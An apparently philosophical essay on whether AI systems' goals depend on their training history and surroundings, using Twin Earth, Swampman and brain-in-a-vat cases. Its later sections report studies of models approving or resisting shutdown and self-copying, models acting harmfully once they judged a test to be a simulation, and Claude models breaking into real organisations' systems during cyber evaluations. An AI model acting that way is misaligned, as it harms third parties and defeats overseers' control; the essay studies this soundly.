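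Several philosophers take intermediate positions. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) argues that models inherit reference from their training data, at least for names and some kind terms. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* calls this use of the causal theory needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, which Koch has since rejected. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a model's names aren't links in human chains of communication, but its outputs can still be true or false because of what its designers intended. That account would fit the clinic assistant, whose designers meant something by "arthritis".

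In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues against the view that chatbots' words refer, and other language models' words do not, because only chatbots have learned from human feedback. On that view, if a model were already so good that this further training changed nothing, the original and the chatbot would be identical, yet only the chatbot's words would refer. Søgaard finds this absurd, given how often engineers copy models. An externalist may not find it absurd, having already accepted that the ants' pattern and Luke's text differ only in history. On Søgaard's own hybrid view, a model's internal map of how things are related fixes the reference of some words, such as colour terms, while communication with people fixes the reference of others, such as names.

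*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that history may connect a model's words to things but points out that this doesn't explain how the connection guides the model's behaviour. If the assistant in our community treats thighs, the word "arthritis" in its instructions may still refer only to joint disease, while something else determines whom it treats. Knowing what the word refers to would therefore not tell the clinic whom the assistant will treat.

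The other paper, *Technohybridism* (2026), asks what happens to a community's meanings when models' outputs become part of its usage. If assistants wrote "arthritis of the thigh" in enough leaflets and patients' letters, doctors might eventually adopt the phrase, which would turn the assistants' mistake into correct usage. A community's usage is a more reliable guide for an agent that defers to it if the agent hasn't written much of what the community reads.

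### Are the theories too human?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) agree that an AI system's content depends on its history and surroundings, but they think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on people. In their main example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes the number mean anything about her creditworthiness. A theory that relies on a speaker's intentions can't explain this if the network has no intentions.

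In 2021, Cappelen and Dever proposed keeping the externalist theories but removing the details that apply only to human beings. One result is the principle that a system can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a famous boxer might be the main source of what a model has learned about the name. By this principle, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the sources of information differ between contexts, but the principle would then need to mention context.

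Cappelen and Dever's 2024 paper goes further and suggests that what makes an AI system's words mean what they do may have no human counterpart. Perhaps what GPT-3, an early language model, means by "snow is white" depends on how Common Crawl, the archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores web pages. Cappelen and Dever recognize the danger of letting any fact count as a source of meaning. They imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, and who cites the positions of its quartz crystals as evidence. To rule this out, they ask what content is for. One suggestion is that what a human name refers to depends on a causal chain because we use names to pass on information about distant things. A theory of content for an AI system would likewise have to explain why the facts it picks out produce content.

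In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund makes three criticisms of Cappelen and Dever. They treat externalism as a contingent fact about how some communities use language. Eklund replies that it might be a necessary truth that a creature can't have thoughts without the right relations to its environment, even if internal facts then determine which of its thoughts share a meaning. He also objects to their hierarchy of explanations, in which one theory explains what fixes meaning, a higher theory explains why those facts fix it, and so on without end. He would prefer one general theory of meaning for every possible language, with specific theories for particular languages. Finally, he doubts that AI is needed to show that theories modelled on humans are too narrow, because Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by a fluke, already causes trouble for any theory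 that requires an evolutionary history.

Eklund's second criticism looks right, but his first leaves the advice to designers mostly intact. Even if an AI needs some contact with the world to have any goals, a clinic assistant has that contact. Whether the local doctors help determine which patients its goal covers can still depend on whether the assistant defers to them.

Cappelen and Dever raise another difficulty. If a system regularly consults a database, it is unclear whether the database is inside the system. If it is, two assistants that look up "arthritis" in different medical dictionaries are not duplicates, and an internalist could agree that their goals differ.

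### Good, right and fair

When visitors from Earth find that Twin Earth's "water" is XYZ, they can stop arguing with the inhabitants about whether the lakes contain water, since the two groups were using the word differently. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that "good" and "right" don't work this way.

Moral Twin Earth cases are used to argue against Richard Boyd's causal theory of moral terms. As *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* explains the theory, a term refers to a property if our use of the term tends, over time, to make our beliefs about that property more accurate. Boyd suggests that "good" refers in this way to a cluster of things that meet human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's own life.

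Horgan and Timmons imagine Moral Twin Earth, where people, much like us, apply the word "right" to actions and institutions, care a great deal about it when deciding what to do, and usually act on it. But the property that regulates their use of the word belongs to an ethics of duties, while the one that regulates ours belongs to an ethics of consequences. If Boyd is correct, someone on Earth who calls an act "right" and someone on Moral Twin Earth who denies it are not contradicting each other. Horgan and Timmons think most people who consider the case would say that the two do disagree. Many philosophers conclude that a moral word's practical role, its connection with decisions and emotions, at least partly fixes its content. Some add that any two concepts with the same practical role must refer to the same property.

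Suppose the two clinics tell their assistants to divide 100 hours of physiotherapy fairly between two equal groups of patients. In the first community, the property that regulates "fair" is doing the most good, and in the second it is giving equal shares. During training, an hour did as much good in one group as in the other, so an equal split always met both standards. Now an hour gives a patient in group A two units of benefit and a patient in group B only one. Giving all the hours to group A produces 200 units, and an equal split produces 150. Because the assistants are duplicates, they make the same choice, which is to split the hours equally.

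On Boyd's theory, the first assistant has failed to be fair by its community's standard and its duplicate has succeeded, just as in the arthritis case. If practical role fixes what "fair" refers to, the two assistants have the same goal, so either both have succeeded or both have failed. The communities disagree about which, so at least one is mistaken. In that case, asking the local experts would not be enough, because a whole community can be wrong about what is fair, while doctors as a group can't be wrong about which ailments their word "arthritis" covers.

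J. L. Dowell replies in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016) that our judgements about this case are poor evidence. Being competent speakers of English gives us some authority about whether our word "water" applies to XYZ, but none about what words mean in a language we don't speak, and the people of Moral Twin Earth speak a different language, however much it sounds like ours. The reply is strong against arguments that rest only on the intuition that the words share a meaning. It is weaker against the observation that the two peoples would have something to argue about if they had to share a hospital, though they could have that argument without contradicting each other, as a couple do when one wants to sell the house and the other wants to keep it.

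*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* tries to avoid relying on disagreement. It imagines a man who is switched between Earth and a planet where "ought" has the same role but a different causal source. If a causal theory is true, he could acquire two "ought" concepts without noticing. He might then combine them in an invalid inference and be unable to find the flaw by reflection. Paul Boghossian had already raised the same problem for "water", so externalists who tolerate it in that case may not be much troubled by it for "ought".

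If Horgan and Timmons are right, a machine's "fair" is about the same thing as ours only if the word plays a similar role in the machine. An assistant that labels plans "fair" in its reports but never changes a plan as a result hardly meets that condition. Meeting it is not entirely reassuring either. An agent that pursued something dreadful under the word "good" might count as having the right goal and a mistaken opinion about it, but it would harm its victims just as much unless criticism could change what it did.

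Designers who want a local standard can avoid the dispute by naming that standard, for example by telling the assistant to follow the clinic's published allocation policy. One competent doctor can tell the assistant whether treating arthritis includes treating thighs, but if the instruction only says "fair" and standards conflict, the assistant should ask the clinic to decide. Before it allocates any physiotherapy hours, it should tell the clinic that splitting them equally, instead of giving them all to group A, would give group B 50 units of benefit but reduce group A's benefit by 100.

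## One trained system copied into two environments

A company that needs a second clinic assistant will usually copy the weights it already has and run the copy somewhere else, rather than train a new one from scratch. But duplicates can arise in other ways, and how two systems came to be alike can affect whether they have the same goal.

### Three kinds of duplicate

*Deployed copies* come from one training run. Suppose engineers train the Earth agent to store water, as before, and save its weights twice. One copy controls a tank on Earth. A ship carries the other to Twin Earth, where it controls a tank beside a lake of XYZ.

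*Separately trained duplicates* come from two training runs on identical data. The Earth agent and the Twin agent are such a pair, with H2O producing the data in one run and XYZ in the other. Training data normally makes a great difference to the result. Cappelen and Dever remark that the network behind SmartCredit, their imaginary credit scorer, could have ended up guessing people's favourite films if its designers had trained it on different data. The Twin Earth runs can produce the same network because the numbers in their data are the same. The engineers would also have to start both runs with the same weights and present the data in the same order, so such a pair is unlikely to arise by accident.

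A *chance duplicate* has had no training. The idea comes from Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman, which Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reproduces. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless held that Swampman has no thoughts. It can't recognise Davidson's friends, he wrote, "since it never cognized anything in the first place".

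For a machine, we can imagine a power surge that fills a blank memory chip with random bits that happen to match the Earth agent's weights. Ruth Millikan reports in *On Swampkinds* that biologists laugh at Swampman because large molecules such as haemoglobin won't form when their ingredients are thrown together. Nothing similar prevents random bits from matching the weights, but for a controller with a million 16-bit weights, the chance is one in 2 to the power of 16 million.

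Only the separately trained duplicates are a Twin Earth pair in Putnam's sense, because Oscar and his twin learned their words around different liquids. The deployed copies both learned everything they know about water from H2O. They are more like Putnam in a case Millikan describes, where someone secretly takes him to Twin Earth and he replaces his twin without noticing.

### Which pairs share a goal

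If training around H2O gives an agent a goal about that natural kind, as Putnam's account of "water" would suggest, then whether two duplicates share the goal depends on the theory of content.

Under causal-historical theories, including Putnam's, a goal is about whatever the agent's concept came from. Teleological theories tie content to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their supporters usually take a thing's function to be the effect that it or its ancestors were selected for. Some versions count learning or conditioning as selection, so training could give a controller's weights a function.

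On present-information theories, a state is about whatever it carries information about now, regardless of its past. This is roughly whatever reliably causes the state in the agent's current surroundings. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett say that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. On any account of narrow content, it is the same for all duplicates.

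The table applies each theory to the three pairs. The chance duplicate controls a tank next to the Earth agent's.

| Theory | Deployed copies, one on each planet | Separately trained duplicates, each at home | Earth agent and chance duplicate, both on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical | Same goal: H2O | Different goals: H2O and XYZ | Only the Earth agent has a goal |
| Teleological | Same goal: H2O | Different goals: H2O and XYZ | Only the Earth agent has a goal |
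| Present-information | Different goals: H2O and XYZ | Different goals: H2O and XYZ | Same goal: H2O |
| Interpretationist | Probably the same: the clear, drinkable liquid | Probably the same: the clear, drinkable liquid | Probably the same: the clear, drinkable liquid |
| Narrow content | Same | Same | Same |

Interpretationism gives only probable answers here, because an interpreter can choose between different attributions. She could say that the copy on Earth wants H2O and the copy on Twin Earth wants XYZ, but attributing a single role goal to both is simpler and predicts every valve that either one opens. Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who knows only how the agent behaves, with Lewis's, who knows all the physical facts about it. When the agents are duplicates, Lewis's interpreter has an advantage only if those facts include the agent's history.

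Davidson's denial that Swampman has thoughts looks awkward given his own view. If behaviour determines what someone thinks, and nobody can tell Swampman from Davidson, then Swampman should have thoughts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a helpful distinction between "pure" and "supplemented" interpretationism. On the pure version, an agent has certain beliefs as long as we can interpret it as having them. On the supplemented version, some background conditions must also hold. Davidson's verdict makes sense if one of those conditions is having learned from the world.

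### Is the chance duplicate's lack of a goal just a matter of words?

It seems odd to say that a machine has no goal when it fills its tank as reliably as the machine next to it. Millikan considers whether the dispute about Swampman is merely verbal, like one that William James settled among campers. They disagreed about whether a man goes round a squirrel if he walks round its tree while the squirrel keeps the trunk between them.

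She also thinks a science needs kinds whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about one member by studying another. We can learn about Davidson from Swampman because they have the same inner structure, and from other people because he and they descend from the same population. But no single kind includes both Swampman and the rest of us, so human psychology doesn't cover Swampman.

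This argument has less force for machines. Deployed copies share a structure and an origin. A chance duplicate shares only the structure, but that is all an engineer needs to predict which valve will open. Origin matters more when something goes wrong. If the Earth agent leaves its tank empty, we can say it has malfunctioned, whereas Millikan holds that Swampman's organs function neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests.

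Machines usually have such an observer. If engineers find the chip and install it to store water, it acquires a function from their purposes, as a computer's trackpad does. Supporters of teleological theories would call this a borrowed goal, because they want to explain how anything comes to have content without relying on someone else's purposes. Suppose instead that the engineers generate random files, test each one on a tank, and keep the first that works. They have selected the file without training it. Justin Garson has proposed that keeping some items and discarding others can count as selection even if nothing is copied. On his proposal, the file might have a function of its own, while an identical file that nobody tested would have none.

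Present-information theories avoid these results, but Millikan argues that they can't determine what any thought is about. Actual encounters are not enough, because Swampman may never come across molybdenum, and he may mistake his "wife's" sister for her in the garden and never find out. The theory has to include possible encounters too, and it needs a principled way to choose among them. If it includes every physically possible encounter, it includes those in which the wife wears a disguise designed to fool him and those in which he is on a testing ground for mechanical rabbits. If it includes only encounters in normal conditions, it needs a standard for what is normal. Millikan thinks this standard depends on how each individual's abilities developed, and so on history, which present-information theories leave out.

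Her objection applies to the deployed copies. If a voyage to Twin Earth is among the encounters that count for the copy on Earth, then its goal covers both H2O and XYZ, and so does the other copy's. The table would then have to show the same goal for both. Engineers could rule this out with a data sheet that limits the controller to one lake, but then the data sheet, rather than the controller's dispositions, would fix the content.

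### Slow switching

The copy on Twin Earth has only just arrived. The question becomes harder if it stays.

Suppose Oscar moves to Twin Earth for good. At first his "water" thoughts are still about H2O, but over years of dealing only with XYZ, they seem to gradually become about XYZ. Philosophers call this slow switching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to Burge (1988) and says that Boghossian (1989) used it to raise difficulties for self-knowledge, because Oscar would not notice the change.

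Engineers stop training many AI systems before release, and the weights stay frozen afterwards. A frozen copy could pump XYZ for fifty years, and all the information in its weights would still have come from H2O. If a system denotes the main source of the information it received in training, as Cappelen and Dever once suggested, the frozen copy always denotes H2O.

If a copy keeps learning, its goal can change. Suppose it trained on a million readings from H2O and now learns from 10,000 readings from XYZ each day. After 100 days, half of its readings have come from each liquid. On day 101, XYZ becomes the main source, and the agent's goal changes from storing H2O to storing XYZ, with no change in its behaviour that day. The exact date depends on the crude assumption that every reading counts equally. An agent that gave more weight to recent readings would probably switch sooner.

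Suppose the copy on Earth also keeps learning. XYZ produces the same readings as H2O, so the two copies update their weights in the same way and remain duplicates. After day 100 they have different goals, which makes them a Twin Earth pair even though the engineers trained only one system.

Frozen weights don't guarantee a fixed goal either. The simulated characters that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss run on a language model whose weights needn't change, but each character adds its observations to a memory file. If the Earth agent had a file like this, most of its entries might eventually come from encounters with XYZ. Whether the goal switched would then depend on how much the file contributes to the agent's concept of water.

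Some teleological theories allow a switch even without a memory file. On "modern history" versions, a thing's function depends on recent selection, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, though its ancestors' forelimbs did. Suppose a Twin Earth town reviews its controllers every year and scraps any that leave it short of XYZ. If it keeps the frozen copy for twenty years because it does this job well, the copy's function has arguably become to store XYZ, though its weights are unchanged.

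Could the agent tell that its goal had changed? Oscar can always think "that thought was about water" and be right, because if his concept of water changes, it changes both in the original thought and in his thought about it. Burge accepts that we know the contents of our own thoughts in this way, but denies that this lets us tell whether two thoughts have the same content. His critics reply that someone who may have switched doesn't know what he is thinking about unless he can rule out XYZ, which is a real possibility for him.

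A tool that logged the agent's goal in the agent's own words would also miss the change, since it would record "store water" on both day 1 and day 200. The agent's old notes would become unreliable too. Suppose that on day 1 it writes "the reserve flask holds water" about a flask of H2O. If it reads the note on day 200 and uses the flask to top up a tank of XYZ, it will mix two liquids because it trusted a note that was true when written. Recording the place and date beside each entry would at least let an engineer find the problem.

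### Do duplicates have the same causal powers?

Whatever their goals are about, duplicates respond to the same readings by opening the same valves. This is the basis of Fodor's 1987 argument that psychology needs narrow content, which has three premises:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of their content.
2. What a thing is able to cause depends only on its intrinsic properties.
3. Wide content is not an intrinsic property.

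It follows that mental states have some other content, which duplicates share, and that this content explains what they do.

The second premise is the controversial one. One reason to accept it is that causation is local, so the lake can affect which valve the controller opens only by first changing something inside the controller. The other reason is that we should compare causal powers in the same surroundings, as with the astronaut lifting weights on the Moon. By that standard the deployed copies have the same causal powers, because if someone swapped them overnight, each tank would fill exactly as it would have otherwise.

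Burge agrees that causation is local but denies that this tells us how to classify causes. For example, we classify a burn as sunburn because the sun caused it, even though the pain comes from the state of the skin. Burge also argues that working psychologists don't follow Fodor's rule, citing David Marr's influential theory of how the brain works out the shapes of things from the light that reaches the eyes. According to Burge, Marr's theory identifies visual states partly by what normally causes them. Segal and Frances Egan dispute this interpretation of Marr.

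Fodor weakened the premise in 1991, accepting that some relations to the surroundings affect what a thing can cause. Being a planet is one example, while being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads makes no difference. His test was roughly that such a property doesn't count as a cause of an outcome if the two are logically connected. Suppose we say that the Earth agent tries to store H2O because its goal is about H2O, while the Twin agent tries to store XYZ. The goal and that description of the behaviour are connected by definition, so on Fodor's test the connection doesn't show any difference in causal power. By 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

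His original argument works well for some of the questions an engineer might ask about the copies. If she asks why the inlet opened at three o'clock, the answer on both planets is that the gauge was below the target. Real copies are less alike than these. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) mention in *Where is the Mind?* that rounding causes slight differences even when one model processes the same text twice. But the copies have the same tendencies, and companies rely on that when they test one copy and release thousands.

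Wide content is more useful for predicting what an agent would do if it learned the truth about itself, as in the case where the Earth agent and the Twin agent shared a tank and each knew which liquid it had trained on. An internalist can correctly reply that the two had received different inputs by then. But the difference in wide content lets us predict, before they receive those inputs, that their behavior will diverge and in which direction.

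### Two copies and ten litres

Deployed copies can share a history and agree about which liquid is water, yet still have conflicting goals. Suppose two copies on Earth, A and B, draw from a single supply of 10 litres. Each might have the goal "I hold water" or the goal "water is stored".

In 1979 the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis both argued that thoughts about oneself are special. Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He already believed that someone was making a mess, but he didn't stop to fix the bag until he thought "I am making a mess". Lewis proposed that the object of such a thought is a property that one believes one has or wants to have. On his view, two copies that each think "I want to hold water" want the same property, but each wants it for itself, so they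 are rivals even though their goals have the same narrow content.

Suppose each copy can pump carefully, which wastes nothing, or fast, which spills a litre. If both pump at the same speed, they get equal amounts. If only one pumps fast, it gets 8 litres and leaves 1 for the other.

| Choices | Litres in A's tank | Litres in B's tank | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
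| A fast, B careful | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| A careful, B fast | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Both fast | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the goal is that water is stored, both copies will pump carefully, because each one raises the total by a litre when it pumps carefully instead of fast. If each copy wants to hold water itself, it gets more by pumping fast whatever the other does. Both therefore pump fast and end up with 4 litres each, when they could have had 5 each by pumping carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

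If A and B are exact duplicates and receive the same inputs, they will make the same choice, so the two middle rows can't happen. A copy that knows this might compare only 5 litres with 4 and pump carefully. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is good reasoning, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. The reasoning may also fail if the copies receive different inputs, such as different tank numbers, because they could then choose differently.

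Engineers can easily create the rivalry without meaning to. If they send ten copies the instruction "keep your tank full", each copy gets a goal about a different tank, but if they send "keep the tanks full", all ten get the same goal. The rivalry also depends on what a copy takes "I" to refer to. If A takes "I" to refer to the weights it shares with B, it counts the water in either tank as its own and has no reason to take any from B.

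### What instances of one model share

The same question arises for language models, because one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin review recent work on which of the things involved, if any, has beliefs and desires. The candidates include the model itself and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behaviour. They propose that instances share some goals, namely to be helpful, honest and harmless, and get others from their prompts. If a buyer and a seller each use an instance of the same model to negotiate, the two instances have the same general aims but want different prices.

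Beckmann and Butlin think even the general aims can differ, because one model can adopt several personas, which are stable characters with their own values and traits. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. For writing a phishing email, the pattern was weak when the model was acting as its usual assistant but strong when it had adopted an "evil" persona. If that is right, two instances with the same weights and training history can have opposite preferences.

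Their own small experiment suggests that the persona depends partly on what has happened inside the model during a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the stored record of its internal activity during its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always said it was a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always said it was a language model. They tested only one conversation with one model, and they call the result preliminary.

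Twin Earth cases don't settle whether the mind, if there is one, belongs to a virtual instance, to the part of an instance that has a single persona, or to the mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears. On the third view, two conversations with the same persona would involve one mind. Some beliefs could still differ between the conversations, since one user might say that it is raining and the other that it is dry.

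The number of AI agents matters for legal liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It warns that two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals. Separately trained duplicates are the extreme case, because if Putnam's argument applies to them, they have different goals even though no test that gives both the same inputs could tell them apart.

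In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether models treat a copy as themselves. They took five open-weight models and trained versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Depending on the set of dialogues, "I" referred to the model's weights, its family, its goal, its preferences or the process currently running. The dialogues stated when "I" would continue and when it would end, but expressed no preference about either.

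Hao and Ho then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. They also asked whether the model approved of a plan to shut it down and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated model.

| What "I" referred to in training | Says the identical deployment is itself | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
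|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The first column of results is not very surprising, since the dialogues about weights, for example, said that anything with the same weights is "you". The answers about replacement are more informative, because the dialogues contained no choices of that kind. But all the answers are choices in imaginary scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also didn't ask copies to divide anything, so the results don't show how two of these models would divide 10 litres of water.

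Still, the results are a reason not to prevent rivalry by teaching copies that they are all one self. Hao and Ho also asked the models whether they would approve making an extra copy of themselves that would do no useful work. Before the added training, 15 per cent of answers approved. For the versions that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences, between 42 and 53 per cent of answers did, partly because these versions had become more willing to approve copying any system. Engineers can instead remove the rivalry by telling the copies that the goal is for water to be stored, no matter which tank it is in, which doesn't teach them anything about what they are.

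## An agent trained in a simulation and used in the physical world

Engineers often train a robot's controller in a computer simulation, where its mistakes cause no physical damage, and then use the same weights to control a physical robot. As in a move from Earth to Twin Earth, the underlying nature of the controller's surroundings changes.

Suppose engineers train an agent, the collector, entirely in a simulated world. They reward it for gathering simulated water, a clear substance that runs downhill and fills containers. Then they connect the collector to a robot in a real building. The robot's cameras produce images much like the simulator's, and the collector begins to fill a tank from a tap. Its goal may be to gather the patterns in computer memory that it gathered in training, physical water, or anything with the structure the two share.

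### Putnam's brain in a vat

In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam discussed a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life and adjusts them when it tries to move. He argued that this brain can't think about vats. A word refers to a thing only if the speaker's use of it has the right causal connection to that thing, and this brain has only ever interacted with the computer. Its word "vat" might refer to vats in the simulation, or to the part of the program that produces them, but not to the physical vat around the brain.

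From this he drew a surprising conclusion about the sentence "I am a brain in a vat":

1. If the speaker has always been in a vat, the sentence means that she is in one of the simulated vats. She isn't, so it is false.
2. If the speaker isn't in a vat, the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is false.
3. So the sentence is false whoever says it.

A common reply is that the argument saves our knowledge of the world by giving up our knowledge of what we mean. If I can't tell which of the two languages I speak, I don't know what I have denied. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) argues that a causal theory of reference doesn't generally have this consequence, but that Putnam can't avoid it because of how he argues for the theory.

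We can apply step 1 to the collector without settling that dispute. Its concept of water came from patterns in the simulator, so it wants those patterns. When the robot fills a tank from the tap, the collector mistakes the liquid for its target, just as a traveller from Earth who has just arrived on Twin Earth would mistake XYZ for water.

This reasoning has a gap, because engineers modelled the simulated water on real water, which makes physical water part of the history of the collector's concept. Putnam ruled out such a connection in his story by stipulating that the machinery came about by chance, so that no programmer linked the brain's words to real things, but most simulators do have programmers. A child who has seen penguins only in picture books wants to meet a penguin, not another picture, and someone might say that the collector likewise wants real water.

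The comparison is weak, though, because the child treats the pictures as pictures of something, while the collector has never treated the simulated water as standing for anything else. The argument works better for a language model, which learned its words from people writing about real water.

### Simulated water as a real thing

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees that a lifelong brain in a vat refers to things in the simulation, and adds that those things exist. The brain's word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which is made of bits inside the computer and is different from ordinary hair. If the brain thinks it has hair, it is right. So the collector did collect something in training, and it met its goal whenever it filled a simulated tank.

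Simulated water isn't what we call water, because our word is tied to our lakes and not to a program on one of our computers. Being made of bits wouldn't by itself disqualify it. Chalmers argues that if we discovered our own universe was a computation, we would conclude that tables, chairs and our hands were made of bits, not that they didn't exist. Presumably the same goes for our lakes.

Chalmers also considers a man who lived an ordinary life until a scientist connected him to a simulation yesterday. He seems to be in a Las Vegas casino and believes that he is, but his belief is false because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the physical city. His older beliefs, such as that there is water in the oceans, are still true. The same pattern holds for the collector, although it moved from a simulation to the physical world. Its records of the pools it drained in training are true, but its report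 that the robot's tank holds "water" is false. Such reports might become true through slow switching if the collector kept learning from physical water for long enough.

Putnam and Chalmers therefore give the same verdict on the robot's tank, but Chalmers allows an exception. He thinks that words such as "action" and "friend" change their reference less easily than "Tucson" and "hair", and that we can truthfully say, in our own language, that an envatted person acts and has friends. This is plausibly because being a friend depends on how someone behaves towards you, not on what they are made of. The collector's notions of collecting, of a full tank and of ten litres are probably like this. If its notion of water is too, it has a role goal, and physical water can satisfy it.

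How much of water's role simulated water plays depends on the simulator. Chalmers argues that a simulation could underlie a physical world, but only if each particle corresponds to an element of the computation that changes as the particle does. The collector's simulator is far less detailed. Its water flows, settles and fills containers, but nobody drinks it and nothing dissolves in it.

Suppose the robot can fill its tank with 6 litres of physical water or 8 litres of white spirit, which is clear but flammable. The old simulator is still running, and the robot could also connect to it over a network and fill a simulated tank with 10 litres of simulated water.

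| Option | Goal: simulated water | Goal: physical water | Goal: the structure they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 litres of physical water | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 litres of white spirit | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 simulated litres in the simulator | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The engineers want the first option, and only the goal in the middle column leads to it. Neither Putnam's argument nor Chalmers's implies that the collector has that goal. If the collector wants simulated water, or the shared structure, it does best by ignoring the robot and going back to the simulator. It would not be deceiving its own sensors, because simulated water is either what it wants or an instance of what it wants. The engineers could specify that the water must be in the robot's tank, but then an agent that wants the shared structure would choose the white spirit.

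For an agent this simple, the shared structure seems the best description of the goal. Nothing in training gave the collector a reason to care what its water was made of, and a role goal explains why it turns on the tap. Engineers who accept this description can improve the goal by improving the simulator, for example by adding simulated people who drink the water and fall ill if it is white spirit.

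### Surroundings that a system can tell apart

Unlike a move to Twin Earth, where XYZ gives the Earth agent exactly the readings that H2O would, a move from a simulator to a building can usually change an agent's behaviour. Real cameras are noisier than simulated ones, real motors lag, and a capable agent may learn to tell which world it is in.

If an agent behaves differently in two places it can tell apart, there are two possible explanations. The agent may have one goal but different beliefs about where it is. For example, a pilot who wants to avoid killing anyone will crash a flight simulator out of curiosity but will never crash a plane. Or the goal itself may refer to the agent's surroundings, as it would if the agent wanted to follow instructions only during tests. Neither explanation involves wide content, so an internalist can accept both.

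Language models can sometimes recognise a test. In September 2026 Anthropic described a simulated security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the limits set in the instructions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

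This makes the result hard to interpret. The newer models might act just as harmfully in the real world after persuading themselves that it was a simulation, or they might recognise the real world and stop. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result generalises. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would need to see how a model acts when it has been told that its real surroundings are simulated. Older Claude models had already been in that situation by accident.

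### What the Claude models took their targets to be

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

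In July, Anthropic attributed the breaches mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In September, it partly withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. The later analysis adds a fourth incident, from January, and reaches different conclusions for different models.

Claude Opus 4.7 took its target to be a real company. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the model assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran the model from points during the attack, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had permission. Its most common guess was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company.

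The researchers then edited the record and let the model continue. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model kept interacting with the company's systems, from 69 per cent of reruns to 67. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero, so the model's false belief was about permission rather than reality.

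An unreleased research model made a different mistake. After its assigned target shut down, it tested whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then attacked systems that it took to be targets set up for other competitors. Later it recognised the name of a real company, said the company was outside the exercise, and stopped. This may have been luck, because when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

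The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident never described its surroundings as simulated. In 79 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, it said that its targets were built for the exercise, and in the other 21 per cent it said that they were real systems taking part in it.

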